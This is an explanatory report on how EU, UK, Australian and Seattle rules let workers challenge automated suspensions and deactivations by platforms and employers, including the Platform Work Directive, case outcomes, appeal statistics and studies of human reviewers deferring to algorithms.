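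Supporters of the change say it lets organisations use automation without stretching the old exceptions to cover it, while people keep the right to have a human look at their case. Critics reply that it puts the burden on the individual, because someone who has just lost an income must understand the notice, find the right contact and argue against a decision that has already taken effect. Little changes for a courier whose platform already relied on the contract exception, because the safeguards are much the same. An employee whose employer could not have met any of the old exceptions loses more protection.

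The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and requires organisations to consider how far profiling contributed to the decision. That could help a worker whose manager simply follows a score. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, and British courts do not have to follow SCHUFA. Some British drivers may still be able to use the EU's version of Article 22. WIE International includes them in its Dutch claim, arguing that the Uber company responsible for their data is established in Amsterdam.

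## What do the EU platform work rules add?

Article 22 of the GDPR stops protecting workers once a competent person has genuinely reviewed their case. The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), goes further for people who get paid work through apps and websites, because most of its rules on software cover decisions that an automated system supports as well as those it takes. A platform therefore cannot avoid these rules by having an employee approve what the software proposes.

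A directive binds governments rather than companies, so each member state had to write this one into national law, a step called transposition. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and most states missed it.

The Directive applies to "digital labour platforms", wherever they are based, if the work takes place in the EU. Such a platform provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The definition can cover a translator working from home as well as a courier. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

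### Which rights cover the self-employed

The main rules on automated decisions protect everyone who works through a platform, but some other rights apply only to employees, including people whom a court or authority reclassifies as employees.

| Right | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the data a platform may use (Article 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Information about automated systems (Article 9) | Yes | Yes |
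| A human decision on suspension or termination (Article 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasons and a review (Article 11) | Yes, except "business users" | Yes |
| No undue pressure from automated systems (Article 12) | No | Yes |
| Consultation of representatives before major software changes (Article 13) | No | Yes |
| A private channel to contact colleagues and unions (Article 20) | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for complaining or using these rights (Articles 22 and 23) | Yes | Yes |

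The exception for business users could matter a good deal. The Directive borrows the term from a 2019 EU regulation on fairness towards businesses that sell through online platforms. The term covers people who, in a professional capacity, offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. A self-employed plumber who finds customers on a website probably qualifies. Whether a courier does is less clear, because the platform often sets the price and may itself sell the delivery. Business users must rely on the 2019 regulation for reasons and a complaints procedure, but Article 10 of the Directive still entitles them to a human decision.

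Under Article 5, a platform worker is presumed to be an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Under Article 4, those facts include the use of automated monitoring and decision-making. A platform that scores its couriers may therefore be creating evidence that it employs them. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date.

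### Data that platforms may not use

Article 7 bans certain uses of personal data by automated systems, from recruitment onward. Most importantly for retaliation, a platform may not process personal data to predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights, including freedom of association and the right to collective bargaining and action. A model that estimates which riders will join a strike would therefore be unlawful even if the platform never punished anyone.

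The Directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to:

- infer trade union membership, political opinions, health or several other sensitive characteristics
- process data on a person's emotional or psychological state
- process private conversations, including those with colleagues and union representatives
- collect data about people while they are neither working nor offering to work.

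Unlike the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, Article 7 has no exception for explicit consent, so a platform could not avoid it by adding a consent box to its terms.

However, these bans depend on what the platform is trying to find out. Deliveroo's ranking in Italy penalised strikers by counting their absences, without trying to predict a strike or infer who belonged to a union. A similar ranking could comply with Article 7, so riders would still need discrimination law to challenge it. Article 10 might help them indirectly. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect people, including their equal treatment at work. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which can mean changing or abandoning the system.

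Article 7's bans cover only automated systems, so they also do not stop a manager from reading a public post about a protest and remembering who wrote it.

The EU rules ban platforms from identifying people by comparing their biometric data with data about people in a database. This wording seems aimed at searches through many faces. Checking a courier's selfie against the courier's own photograph is probably still allowed if it complies with the GDPR, so the false rejections described earlier could continue.

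### What platforms must disclose

Article 9 requires platforms to explain their automated systems in writing and in plain language by a person's first working day, before any changes that affect working conditions, and whenever the person asks. The explanation must cover the main factors in a decision, their relative importance, and how a person's data or behaviour affects the result. It must also give the grounds for restricting, suspending or terminating accounts.

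The drivers who sued Uber and Ola had to appeal to get much of this information, and they got it only after the companies had acted. Advance disclosure helps people avoid penalties as well as contest them. A rider who knows that missed Saturday shifts lower their score can work out beforehand how a strike would affect it. That knowledge could deter the rider from striking, but it also gives a union something specific to object to.

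Employees' representatives receive more detailed information about a system before the platform starts using it, and they must also receive the platform's data protection impact assessment. If a platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for an expert to help their representatives during a consultation, as long as the expert is necessary and the cost is proportionate.

### A person must make the decision

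Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule has no exception for consent, contractual necessity or emergencies, so software could no longer block riders on its own for holding too much cash, as it did at Foodinho.

Under the Directive, an employee on duty can still suspend a driver within minutes of an assault accusation, because the platform does not have to hear the driver first. But the Directive does require someone to be on duty, even when a face check fails at midnight.

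Judging by Foodinho's figures, the cost of review seems manageable, though platforms may object to it. The company closed or blocked about 165 accounts a day in 2022. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 14 hours, or roughly two people's working day. At 15 minutes each, it would take about five people, for a company with some 36,500 active couriers. Night shifts and busy periods would raise the number of reviewers needed, though probably not enough to make the rule unworkable.

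The Directive is less clear about how carefully a person must review a suspension before approving it. Article 10(2) says that staff who oversee automated systems need the competence, training and authority to override them, and it protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. But it does not expressly set the same standard for an employee who approves a single suspension. A platform could argue that someone who approves 200 proposals in an afternoon satisfies Article 10(5), because a human being made each decision. Courts may well reject this argument, because it would leave the rule with almost no effect and because the Amsterdam appeal court, applying the GDPR, did not accept Uber's unproven account of its reviewers.

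### Reasons, review and correction

Article 11 gives a person several ways to challenge a decision that software made or supported. For a suspension or termination, the platform must provide a written statement of reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person who can discuss the facts and has the training and authority to do so.

The person, or a representative where national law allows it, can then ask for a review. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks of receiving the request, and the reply must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". A standard message about a breach of the terms and conditions, such as the one Glovo's system sent to a dead rider, would not meet that requirement.

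If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it without delay, and within two weeks of adopting it at the latest. If the platform cannot correct the decision, it must offer adequate compensation. Article 18 adds a general right to compensation for breaches of the Directive, which matters because restoring an account does not replace the income lost in the meantime.

Article 11 does not require the reviewer to be independent of the person who made the decision. Someone unhappy with the reply can go to court, and Article 21 lets courts order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. National data protection authorities also enforce Articles 7 to 11 where they concern data protection. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for the most serious breaches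 of the GDPR.

### Who has to prove retaliation

Two articles of the Directive deal with retaliation. Article 22 requires member states to protect people from adverse treatment that results from a complaint to the platform or from proceedings to enforce the Directive. Such treatment can include a lower ranking or fewer orders. Article 23 bans platforms from dismissing people, ending their contracts or taking equivalent action against them for exercising their rights under the Directive.

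Article 23 also shifts part of the burden of proof to the platform. Someone who suspects retaliation can ask the platform to give its grounds in writing. In court, the person must first establish facts from which a judge may presume retaliation. These might include that the platform closed the account two days after a request for an explanation, while a colleague with the same record kept theirs. The platform then has to prove that it acted for another reason. Member states need not apply this shift where the court itself investigates the facts, and it does not normally apply in criminal cases.

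Article 22 contains no such rule on proof. A rider whose orders stopped after a complaint may therefore have a harder case to prove than one whose account the platform closed, even though both may have lost their income.

Article 23 also protects only the exercise of "the rights provided for in this Directive", and the Directive does not create a right to strike or protest. People who organise a protest must generally rely on national law or other EU rules for protection, such as the Whistleblower Directive if they report a breach of law.

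### A rider suspended after a protest

Suppose a self-employed rider, who isn't a business user, works in a country whose law follows the Directive closely. On Saturday 27 February 2027 she leads a protest over pay outside the platform's office.

On Monday 1 March, the platform's fraud software flags a worker for cancelling too many orders and proposes suspending her. An employee approves the suspension, which takes effect at noon. The platform must give her written reasons that day. If the software had locked her account by itself, the platform would have broken Article 10(5) even if she had committed fraud.

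On **Tuesday 2 March**, she calls the contact person and explains that the orders came from a restaurant that had closed early. She also asks for a review in writing.

**Monday 15 March.** If the suspension infringed her rights, this is the last day for the platform to correct it.

**Tuesday 16 March.** This is the last day for the platform to answer her request.

The deadline for correcting the decision therefore falls a day before the deadline for replying to her. If she had waited until 10 March to ask for a review, the platform could have replied as late as 24 March, nine days after the deadline for correcting the mistake. Read literally, Article 11 counts the correction period from the original decision and the reply period from her request. National laws or courts may have to reconcile the two.

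She could lose two weeks' income even if the platform meets both deadlines. If she earns €80 a day, six days a week, that is €960. The Directive does not oblige the platform to pay her during the review, so she may have to claim the money afterwards.

She would find it harder to show that the platform punished her for the protest. The suspension came two days later, which is suspicious, but leading a protest is not in itself a right under the Directive. If she invited other riders through the private channel that Article 20 requires, she can argue that the platform punished her for using it. She would have a stronger claim if she had also asked, the week before, how her score worked. The platform might reply that Article 23 covers only terminations and equivalent actions. A two-week suspension may not count as equivalent, but one with no end date probably would. If the platform restored her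 account and then gave her fewer orders because she had asked for a review, Article 22 would apply.

The GDPR would give the suspended worker less protection than the platform rules would. Because an employee approved her suspension, Article 22 would apply only if she could show that the approval was symbolic.

| | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with significant effects (Article 22) | Decisions that software takes or supports |
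| Can software suspend her alone? | Yes, if an exception applies | No |
| When she gets an explanation | On request, if Article 22 applies | In writing, by the day the suspension takes effect |
| Deadline for answering her | Usually one month, sometimes up to three | Two weeks |
| Protection if she uses her rights | No specific rule on dismissal | Articles 22 and 23 |
| Can she enforce it against a private platform without a national law? | Yes | No |

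The Directive would also have helped Marco Tuttolomondo, the Palermo rider whose emails got only automatic replies. Foodinho would have had to give him a substantiated answer within two weeks of any request for review.

### Four countries on time

Only four of the 27 EU member states met the deadline to implement the law, according to a report for the news site EUobserver (Stawiska, 2026). Haász (2026) cites the same count and names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia.

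On 1 December, a day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The timing may explain why they left out Lithuania. They found that about half of the other countries were debating legislation, while eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France's labour minister had already said the country would be late.

Some countries that missed the deadline already have some of the rules the Directive requires. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive. About ten more states had finished consultations or published plans. Interia's opinion piece *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026) reports that Poland also missed the deadline, and criticises the government for exposing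 the country to fines.

Part of the German debate is about who employs food delivery riders. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) write in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, saw an "urgent need for action" and urged the government to present a bill. It also suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher agree that banning subcontracted labour in food delivery would help. If a subcontractor employs the rider but the platform's software controls the account, each company can blame the other for a suspension. Article 3 of the Directive requires member states to give these riders the same protection as those who contract with the platform directly, but leaves them to work out how.

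Riders in the four countries may have different rights even if every country passes its law on time. Each state decides, for example, how far representatives can act for self-employed people and whether to go beyond the Directive's minimum. National law could also settle when the period for correcting a suspension begins. Platforms have lobbied over these choices. Delano reported that, after the EU agreed the Directive, Uber called for national laws that protect platform workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer".

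Stawiska reports that unions fear some countries will use the new laws to weaken existing ones. Under Article 26, the Directive is not a valid ground for reducing the general level of protection that platform workers already have, but a government could still try to reduce it on other grounds.

### What a rider elsewhere can rely on

The Court of Justice of the EU has long held that people cannot enforce an untransposed directive directly against a private company. A rider in Berlin therefore cannot sue a platform simply for missing the two-week deadline in Article 11.

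The rider can still rely on the GDPR, which applies without a national law. National courts must also interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. A court might read a general duty to perform contracts in good faith as requiring a platform to explain a suspension, but it could not impose a two-week deadline that contradicts a national statute.

A rider may also claim damages from the state for failing to transpose the Directive. Missing the deadline altogether counts as a serious breach, but the rider must show that the Directive was meant to give them the right in question and that the delay caused the loss. If a suspension cost the rider €960, legal fees could easily exceed the claim.

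Older national laws may offer more than the EU rules. Spain's 2021 Rider Law gave food couriers employment status and set rules for algorithmic transparency, according to EUobserver. But Glovo, the largest company, kept hiring riders as self-employed contractors after the law passed, so a rider may have to go to court even where the law is clear.

The Commission can put pressure on late governments. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on the day of the deadline, Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu urged them to transpose the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission's first formal step is a letter of notice, and the Court of Justice can eventually impose fines. Simet and Bacciarelli write that the Court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for transposing another directive late. Fines give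 governments a reason to act, but the money does not go to the workers who went without protection.

### Warehouse and office employees

The Directive does not cover most of the people in the warehouse and office cases described earlier, because scoring staff does not turn an ordinary employer into a digital labour platform. A driver who accepts parcel deliveries through an app may have the right to a human decision, but the person who packed the parcels does not, even if the same company's software scores both.

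National dismissal law often gives employees outside platform work a right to reasons and a court hearing, which many self-employed couriers lack. These employees lose out most on penalties short of dismissal. An office worker locked out of her email for a week because of her risk level has no right under the Directive to written reasons, a contact person or a reply within two weeks.

The GDPR cannot fill this gap alone. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or excessive pressure. The French ruling that Amazon's scanner indicators were lawful illustrates their point.

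### What the AI Act requires of employers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It classes some AI systems used at work as high-risk, including those intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal, for assigning tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or for monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour.

*Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the AI Act places fewer and lighter duties on employers than on the companies that provide high-risk systems. Employers must inform workers before using such a system and ensure human oversight. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months if they control them, which could help someone contest an old warning. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision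 that significantly affects them.

None of these rules bans an employer from automating a suspension, and the Act does not cover every score. Software that adds up scanner gaps and compares the total with 30 minutes probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, because it only follows rules that people wrote. A warehouse worker could therefore lose a job over a simple threshold without the protection that would apply if a machine learning model had recommended the dismissal.

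The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work is also narrower than the Directive's. It covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It therefore does not cover software that searches employees' messages for angry words. A platform still could not use such software on its riders, because Article 7 of the Directive bans processing any personal data on their emotional state.

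The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for employment systems until as late as December 2027, so they may not apply to a dismissal in late 2026. The ban on emotion recognition has applied since February 2025.

### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could extend some of the platform rules to ordinary workplaces, but it had not adopted a proposal by early December 2026. *Euroopassa tarvitaan panostuksia työn laatuun* (2026), a 3 December article from FinUnions, the Brussels office of Finland's trade unions, gave 15 December as the expected date for the proposal.

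Parliament asked for a law of this kind in its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). According to Pape, it wanted a directive guaranteeing transparency, human oversight and consultation of workers. Agence Europe reported that the Commission promised to respond with a legislative act, depending on the outcome of its consultation with unions and employers.

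Algorithmic management is one of five areas in the consultation, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, fair green and digital transitions, and enforcement. According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026), it was still unclear in August whether the Commission would propose new measures in all five, or what legal form the Act would take.

In *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action*, the European Trade Union Confederation calls for binding rules on AI at work based on a "human-in-control" principle. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano more specifically want a ban on monitoring union activity, a right to independent human review, and a duty to suspend harmful systems. They would also keep employers responsible for software they buy. Independent review would go beyond the Platform Work Directive, which lets the platform review its own decisions.

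Other unions have different priorities. When 800 workers rallied outside the Commission on 1 December, their demands centred on subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections, according to EFBWW, the European construction workers' federation. These issues may draw negotiators' attention away from algorithmic management.

Employers doubt that new rules are necessary. BusinessEurope (2026), their main EU-level organisation, is "not convinced" that one act should tackle so many issues, and wants the EU to simplify existing laws, including the Platform Work Directive. Germany's employers' confederation, BDA (2026), warns that more legislation would fragment the rules further and put at risk up to €330 billion in economic gains from generative AI. BDA adds in its later *Position paper on the European Commission's proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026) that many EU and national rules already cover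 algorithmic management.

Employers are right that several laws overlap, and a company could reasonably struggle to tell which apply to one piece of software. But counting the laws does little to show whether an employee can get a wrongful warning reversed. The €330 billion estimate is also weak evidence against rules on suspension, because it concerns the large-scale use of generative AI, and a company can use a chatbot to draft contracts while still having a person decide whom to discipline.

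There is some evidence that employers can involve workers without making the technology less useful. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to generalize from, and consulting staff about new software is a smaller burden than giving written reasons for each penalty.

Even a strong proposal for the Quality Jobs Act would take years to help anyone. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, almost five years before the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If the Quality Jobs Act is also a directive and moves at the same pace, it will not protect warehouse and office employees until late 2031, or later in countries that miss the deadline.

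## Do appeals against automated suspensions work?

A suspended worker can normally appeal to the company first. The EU's platform rules require the company to answer within two weeks, but a quick answer is of little use to workers if the company rejects every appeal. In some places workers can then go to a public tribunal, and in most they can go to court if they can afford it.

| | The company | A tribunal, such as Australia's | A court |
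|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform's staff, or possibly its software | An independent official | A judge |
| What the worker sees | Often a standard message, but in Seattle every record behind the decision | The evidence the company files, plus documents the tribunal orders it to produce | The same, under stricter rules of evidence |
| How long it takes | Minutes to several weeks | Four to nine months in the cases below | Under ten months for the Palermo rider, over two years for the Uber Eats courier who failed face checks |
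| Does pay continue? | Rarely for gig workers | No, but the tribunal can order lost pay | Usually not, but the judge can award back pay or damages |

An office employee suspended on full pay can wait nine months for an independent decision, but a suspended courier with no income may have to accept whatever the company offers in the first week.

### Australia's unfair deactivation scheme

Since 26 February 2025, self-employed gig workers in Australia have been able to challenge a deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. They have 21 days to apply. The Commission can order the platform to restore the account and pay lost earnings. A deactivation that complies with the official Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code is not unfair, so many cases depend on whether the platform followed the Code.

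The scheme excludes anyone who has worked on the platform for less than six months. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), a website's summary of a Commission decision, describes a driver who started with Uber on 8 November 2025 and lost his account on 3 May 2026. The Commission could not hear his claim because he was five days short of six months.

There seem to have been few applications. The Fair Work Commission numbers its cases, and one from 30 December 2025 was number 384, which suggests about 380 applications in the scheme's first ten months. By comparison, the Commission's *Quarterly report 2nd quarter 2025-26* records 4,841 ordinary unfair dismissal applications in the last three months of 2025 alone.

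Several drivers and couriers have won.

| Worker | Uber closed the account | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad Shareef Hotak | 8 April 2025 | 23 September 2025 | Reactivation and lost pay |
| Mr Al Hussein | 10 June 2025 | October 2025 | Reactivation, as Uber had not established misconduct |
| Zeeshan Aslam Khan | 29 July 2025 | 12 January 2026 | The Commission upheld his claim |
| Umair Ayyub | 8 July 2025 | 10 April 2026, on appeal | Reactivation and lost pay |

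Other workers have lost. Fair Work Mate summarises two failed claims. One failed after two passengers complained that the driver had asked for payment outside the app, and three complaints about a man's driving led to the failure of the other. These decisions cannot be used to calculate a success rate because they leave out cases that the two sides settled or the worker dropped.

Uber could not avoid a lost-pay order by reinstating Hotak before the Fair Work Commission ruled on his case. According to TWU's *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory* (2025), a statement from the transport union that ran the case, passengers had assaulted him after he told them to stop using drugs in his car. *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) records that Uber reactivated him voluntarily, then argued that the Commission could no longer order lost pay. The Commission rejected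 this argument, which would have let a platform wait to see who sued, reinstate those few people and owe them nothing.

Compensation is modest. Fair Work Mate reports that Uber had to pay one driver A$10,609.53 after suspending him in November 2025 and letting him back in July 2026. He had also been driving for a rival app, which presumably reduced his loss.

Waiting times may grow. In The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’*, the Commission's general manager called its rising workload "unsustainable" and said more people were bringing dismissal claims without a lawyer, often relying on AI-generated advice.

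### How Umair Ayyub got his account back

Ayyub delivered food for Uber Eats in Canberra. He had made more than 5,856 deliveries without a recorded complaint about a defective order, according to HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*. Uber introduced a minimum satisfaction rating of 85% in late 2024 but did not tell him about it until 21 February 2025.

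Customers and merchants gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and only 7.2% of deliveries received a rating. Of the courier's last 100 ratings before Uber's preliminary notice, 20 were negative, and nine of those had no explanation. Without those nine, his rating would have been 80 out of 91, or about 88%, and he would have passed. One merchant complained that he carried no delivery bag. He said he always used one, and Uber did not challenge that evidence.

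Uber also applied a second test that it never disclosed, requiring 85% over the last ten rated trips. With only ten ratings, two thumbs down are enough to fail. A courier who pleases 90% of the people who rate him would still fail this test at any given moment with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%.

Uber automated every step up to the preliminary notice. A team in the Philippines or India then read Ayyub's reply, but Uber allowed the team to consider only five matters, which did not include his explanations about parking, traffic and apartment buildings. After his final warning, his rating for new trips rose to 85.7%, but older ratings kept his running score below the threshold. Uber decided on 3 June to remove him and took five weeks to tell him.

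A single member of the Commission at first ruled against him in January 2026, and two earlier decisions had found the 85% threshold reasonable. Three members heard his appeal and held that the Code requires a judgement that "would need to be made by a human actor". They also objected that Uber had judged him partly on ratings from before he knew the standard, and that its warnings did not mention his right to help from a union.

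The applicants in the two earlier cases represented themselves, whereas Ayyub had a union and a barrister. The threshold was the same in all three cases, so legal help probably made a difference. Ayyub's reviewers had less freedom than the Amazon managers at Staten Island, who could at least excuse toilet breaks.

### Seattle's ordinance

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers delivery couriers and some other app workers, but not ride-hail drivers. HKM Employment Attorneys' class action complaint, *Slawson v. DoorDash, Inc* (2026), sets out the platforms' duties. A platform must investigate fairly before it deactivates someone and show that the alleged violation probably happened. It must give 14 days' notice and hand over the records it relied on, certified by a person with authority to reinstate the worker. If the platform withholds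 the records, a court presumes that the platform broke the law unless it offers clear and convincing evidence otherwise.

The notice period lets a courier keep earning during the first two weeks of a dispute. A platform can skip the notice for "egregious misconduct" such as assault, but it must still provide the records. The EU's Platform Work Directive has no similar notice period.

The ordinance also bans some reasons for deactivation. A platform may not remove someone solely because of an average customer rating, so Uber could not have relied on its Australian threshold alone in Seattle. Uber's *Seattle deactivations policy* rules out deactivating couriers for talking to the media or public officials about working conditions, which the Palermo rider did on television.

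A courier must first use the company's appeal process, and can sue once the company replies or after 14 days. But until 31 May 2027 the city may check only whether a platform followed the required steps, not whether it had a good reason, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. By March 2026 the office had heard from 249 workers, helped more than 30 get their accounts back and made companies redo the process in over 20 cases, according to its *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026). The class action complaint alleges that DoorDash alone deactivated covered workers' accounts thousands of times after the ordinance took effect. If so, the city has helped only a small fraction of the workers affected.

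Jason Slawson, who brought the class action, alleges that DoorDash ignored most of these duties. He had made more than 4,700 deliveries and completed 99% of the orders he accepted. At 1:02 a.m. on 2 June 2025, after a shift in which he had waited about 20 minutes for an order at a crowded shop, the app notified him that DoorDash had deactivated him for a "pattern" of abandoned orders. He appealed that morning, and DoorDash rejected the appeal within minutes. Its standard email said he had given no substantive information, although DoorDash had not told him which orders it meant.

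The following month, after the city contacted DoorDash, an employee called him and gave a different reason. The company's data showed him driving at more than 300 miles an hour in a small hybrid car, and placed him in Germany. DoorDash agreed to reinstate him. These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them. If they are accurate, anyone who looked at the location data could have seen that it was wrong, and DoorDash answered the first appeal too quickly for a person to have looked.

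Uber and Instacart sued to block the ordinance, arguing that it violated their right to free speech by forcing them to publish policies they disagreed with, and that its demand for policies "reasonably related" to safe and efficient operations was too vague. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected both arguments in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* on 4 March 2026. All three judges thought the wording was clear enough, but one thought the speech claim raised serious questions. The court was ruling only on whether to block the ordinance temporarily, so it did not finally decide the case. The companies asked for a rehearing, which the city opposed in June (Morse, 2026, *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*).

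### What a reversal rate can show

The best figures come from an earlier Seattle scheme for Uber and Lyft drivers. Between July 2021 and January 2023, a union-run centre helped them challenge deactivations, with arbitration available if the company refused. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) analysed about 1,400 of the centre's cases. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that around 80% of the drivers the centre helped got their accounts back. The median suspension for those who succeeded lasted 111 days.

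More than half of the suspensions concerned minor matters, such as an expired licence or a scanned document where the company wanted the original. A driver who renews a licence gets the account back, but the suspension may have been correct when it began, so the 80% figure does not show that 80% of the suspensions were wrong. Lyft also objected that the researchers looked only at the centre's cases and not at other ways of asking for a review. Drivers whose problems Lyft fixed in a day would not have needed the centre, so the study would have missed them.

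The study also found that drivers of colour and white drivers lost their accounts at similar rates, but that drivers of colour regained them more often. Schwartz and colleagues took this to mean that platforms more often suspended drivers of colour over problems that could be resolved. This explanation fits the data, but differences in who sought the centre's help could produce the same pattern.

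A hypothetical example shows how misleading a reversal rate can be. Two platforms each suspend 1,000 workers, 300 of them wrongly. Among workers who appeal, reviewers at both platforms reinstate 90% of those wrongly suspended and 10% of those rightly suspended. One platform puts an appeal button in its app, and the other hides its appeal form.

| | Easy appeal | Hidden appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent workers who appeal | 300 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
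| Guilty workers who appeal | 300 of 700 | 20 of 700 |
| Successful appeals | 300 of 600 | 56 of 80 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 70% |
| Innocent workers reinstated | 270 | 54 |

The platform with the higher reversal rate leaves 246 innocent people without work, against 30 at the other.

A low reinstatement rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a third platform wrongly suspends only 20 people. All 20 appeal, along with 380 guilty workers, and the same reviewers reinstate 56 of the 400, or 14%. A careless platform that rejects almost every appeal unread could publish the same figure. Slawson's lawyers say DoorDash's reports to the city show that it reinstates only a "minute percentage" of deactivated drivers. That percentage is of all deactivated drivers, including any who never appealed, so it cannot be compared with the 80%.

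Counts of appeals can also leave out the hardest cases, because the rules may bar drivers from appealing them. A statewide system has replaced the Seattle centre. Under a 2023 agreement, Uber must answer requests for information within two weeks. If the two sides cannot settle an appeal informally within 30 days, it goes to a formal process in which Uber must show just cause. But drivers cannot appeal a deactivation for fraud, assault or harassment, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. A driver whom software has wrongly flagged for fraud therefore has no appeal under the agreement.

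Some reversals also reinstate workers who may have done what the platform accused them of. McNamara (2026), in *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints*, reports that an Australian driver regained his account despite more than 15 complaints about safety and conduct, because Uber had not followed the Code. Passengers might reasonably object to that result, but Uber could have addressed the problem by investigating the complaints properly.

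A regulator could get a much better measure of how well appeals work by having independent reviewers recheck a random sample of all suspensions, including those nobody appealed. It could then estimate how many suspensions were wrong and how many of those were overturned on appeal.

### Whether human reviewers correct the software

Most of these safeguards depend on someone being willing to disagree with a score, and recent experiments give some reason to doubt that people will. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one built to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

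*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) found something similar with 528 people who screened CVs for 16 occupations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

People may defer to advice whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert and asked them to make decisions about teachers' employment. In three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. If that holds elsewhere, replacing the score with a consultant's report would not make reviewers more independent.

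The most encouraging evidence comes from a study of real work, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which looked at staff who screened calls about child welfare in an American county. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They could not have known about the fault, but they had the details of the call and could look up the family's records.

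That difference may matter more than any instruction to be sceptical. A reviewer who sees only the score has no other evidence to compare it with. Uber's team had Ayyub's explanation but were not allowed to use most of it. However, none of these four studies tested appeals against suspensions. A reviewer who hears from the accused worker might do better than one who sees only a CV, though a reviewer whose manager expects a certain number of rejections might do worse.

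### When nobody can recalculate the score

Even a careful, independent reviewer cannot correct a score they cannot check. Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS to judge its teachers. The software compared students' test results with a statistical model's predictions and attributed part of the difference to the teacher. A low score could contribute to a dismissal. SAS treated the program as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce the calculation.

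The teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district accepted that a score might be wrong because of a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code, but it would not correct one teacher's score on request. The analysis could be rerun only for the whole district, which would have to pay for it again, and a rerun might change every other teacher's score.

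In May 2017 a federal judge let the union's claim of unfair procedure go to trial, because teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He rejected the union's other constitutional claims, including the argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. The two sides settled that October, before trial, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. The constitutional right at issue protects people from public employers, so a courier could not use it against a private platform.

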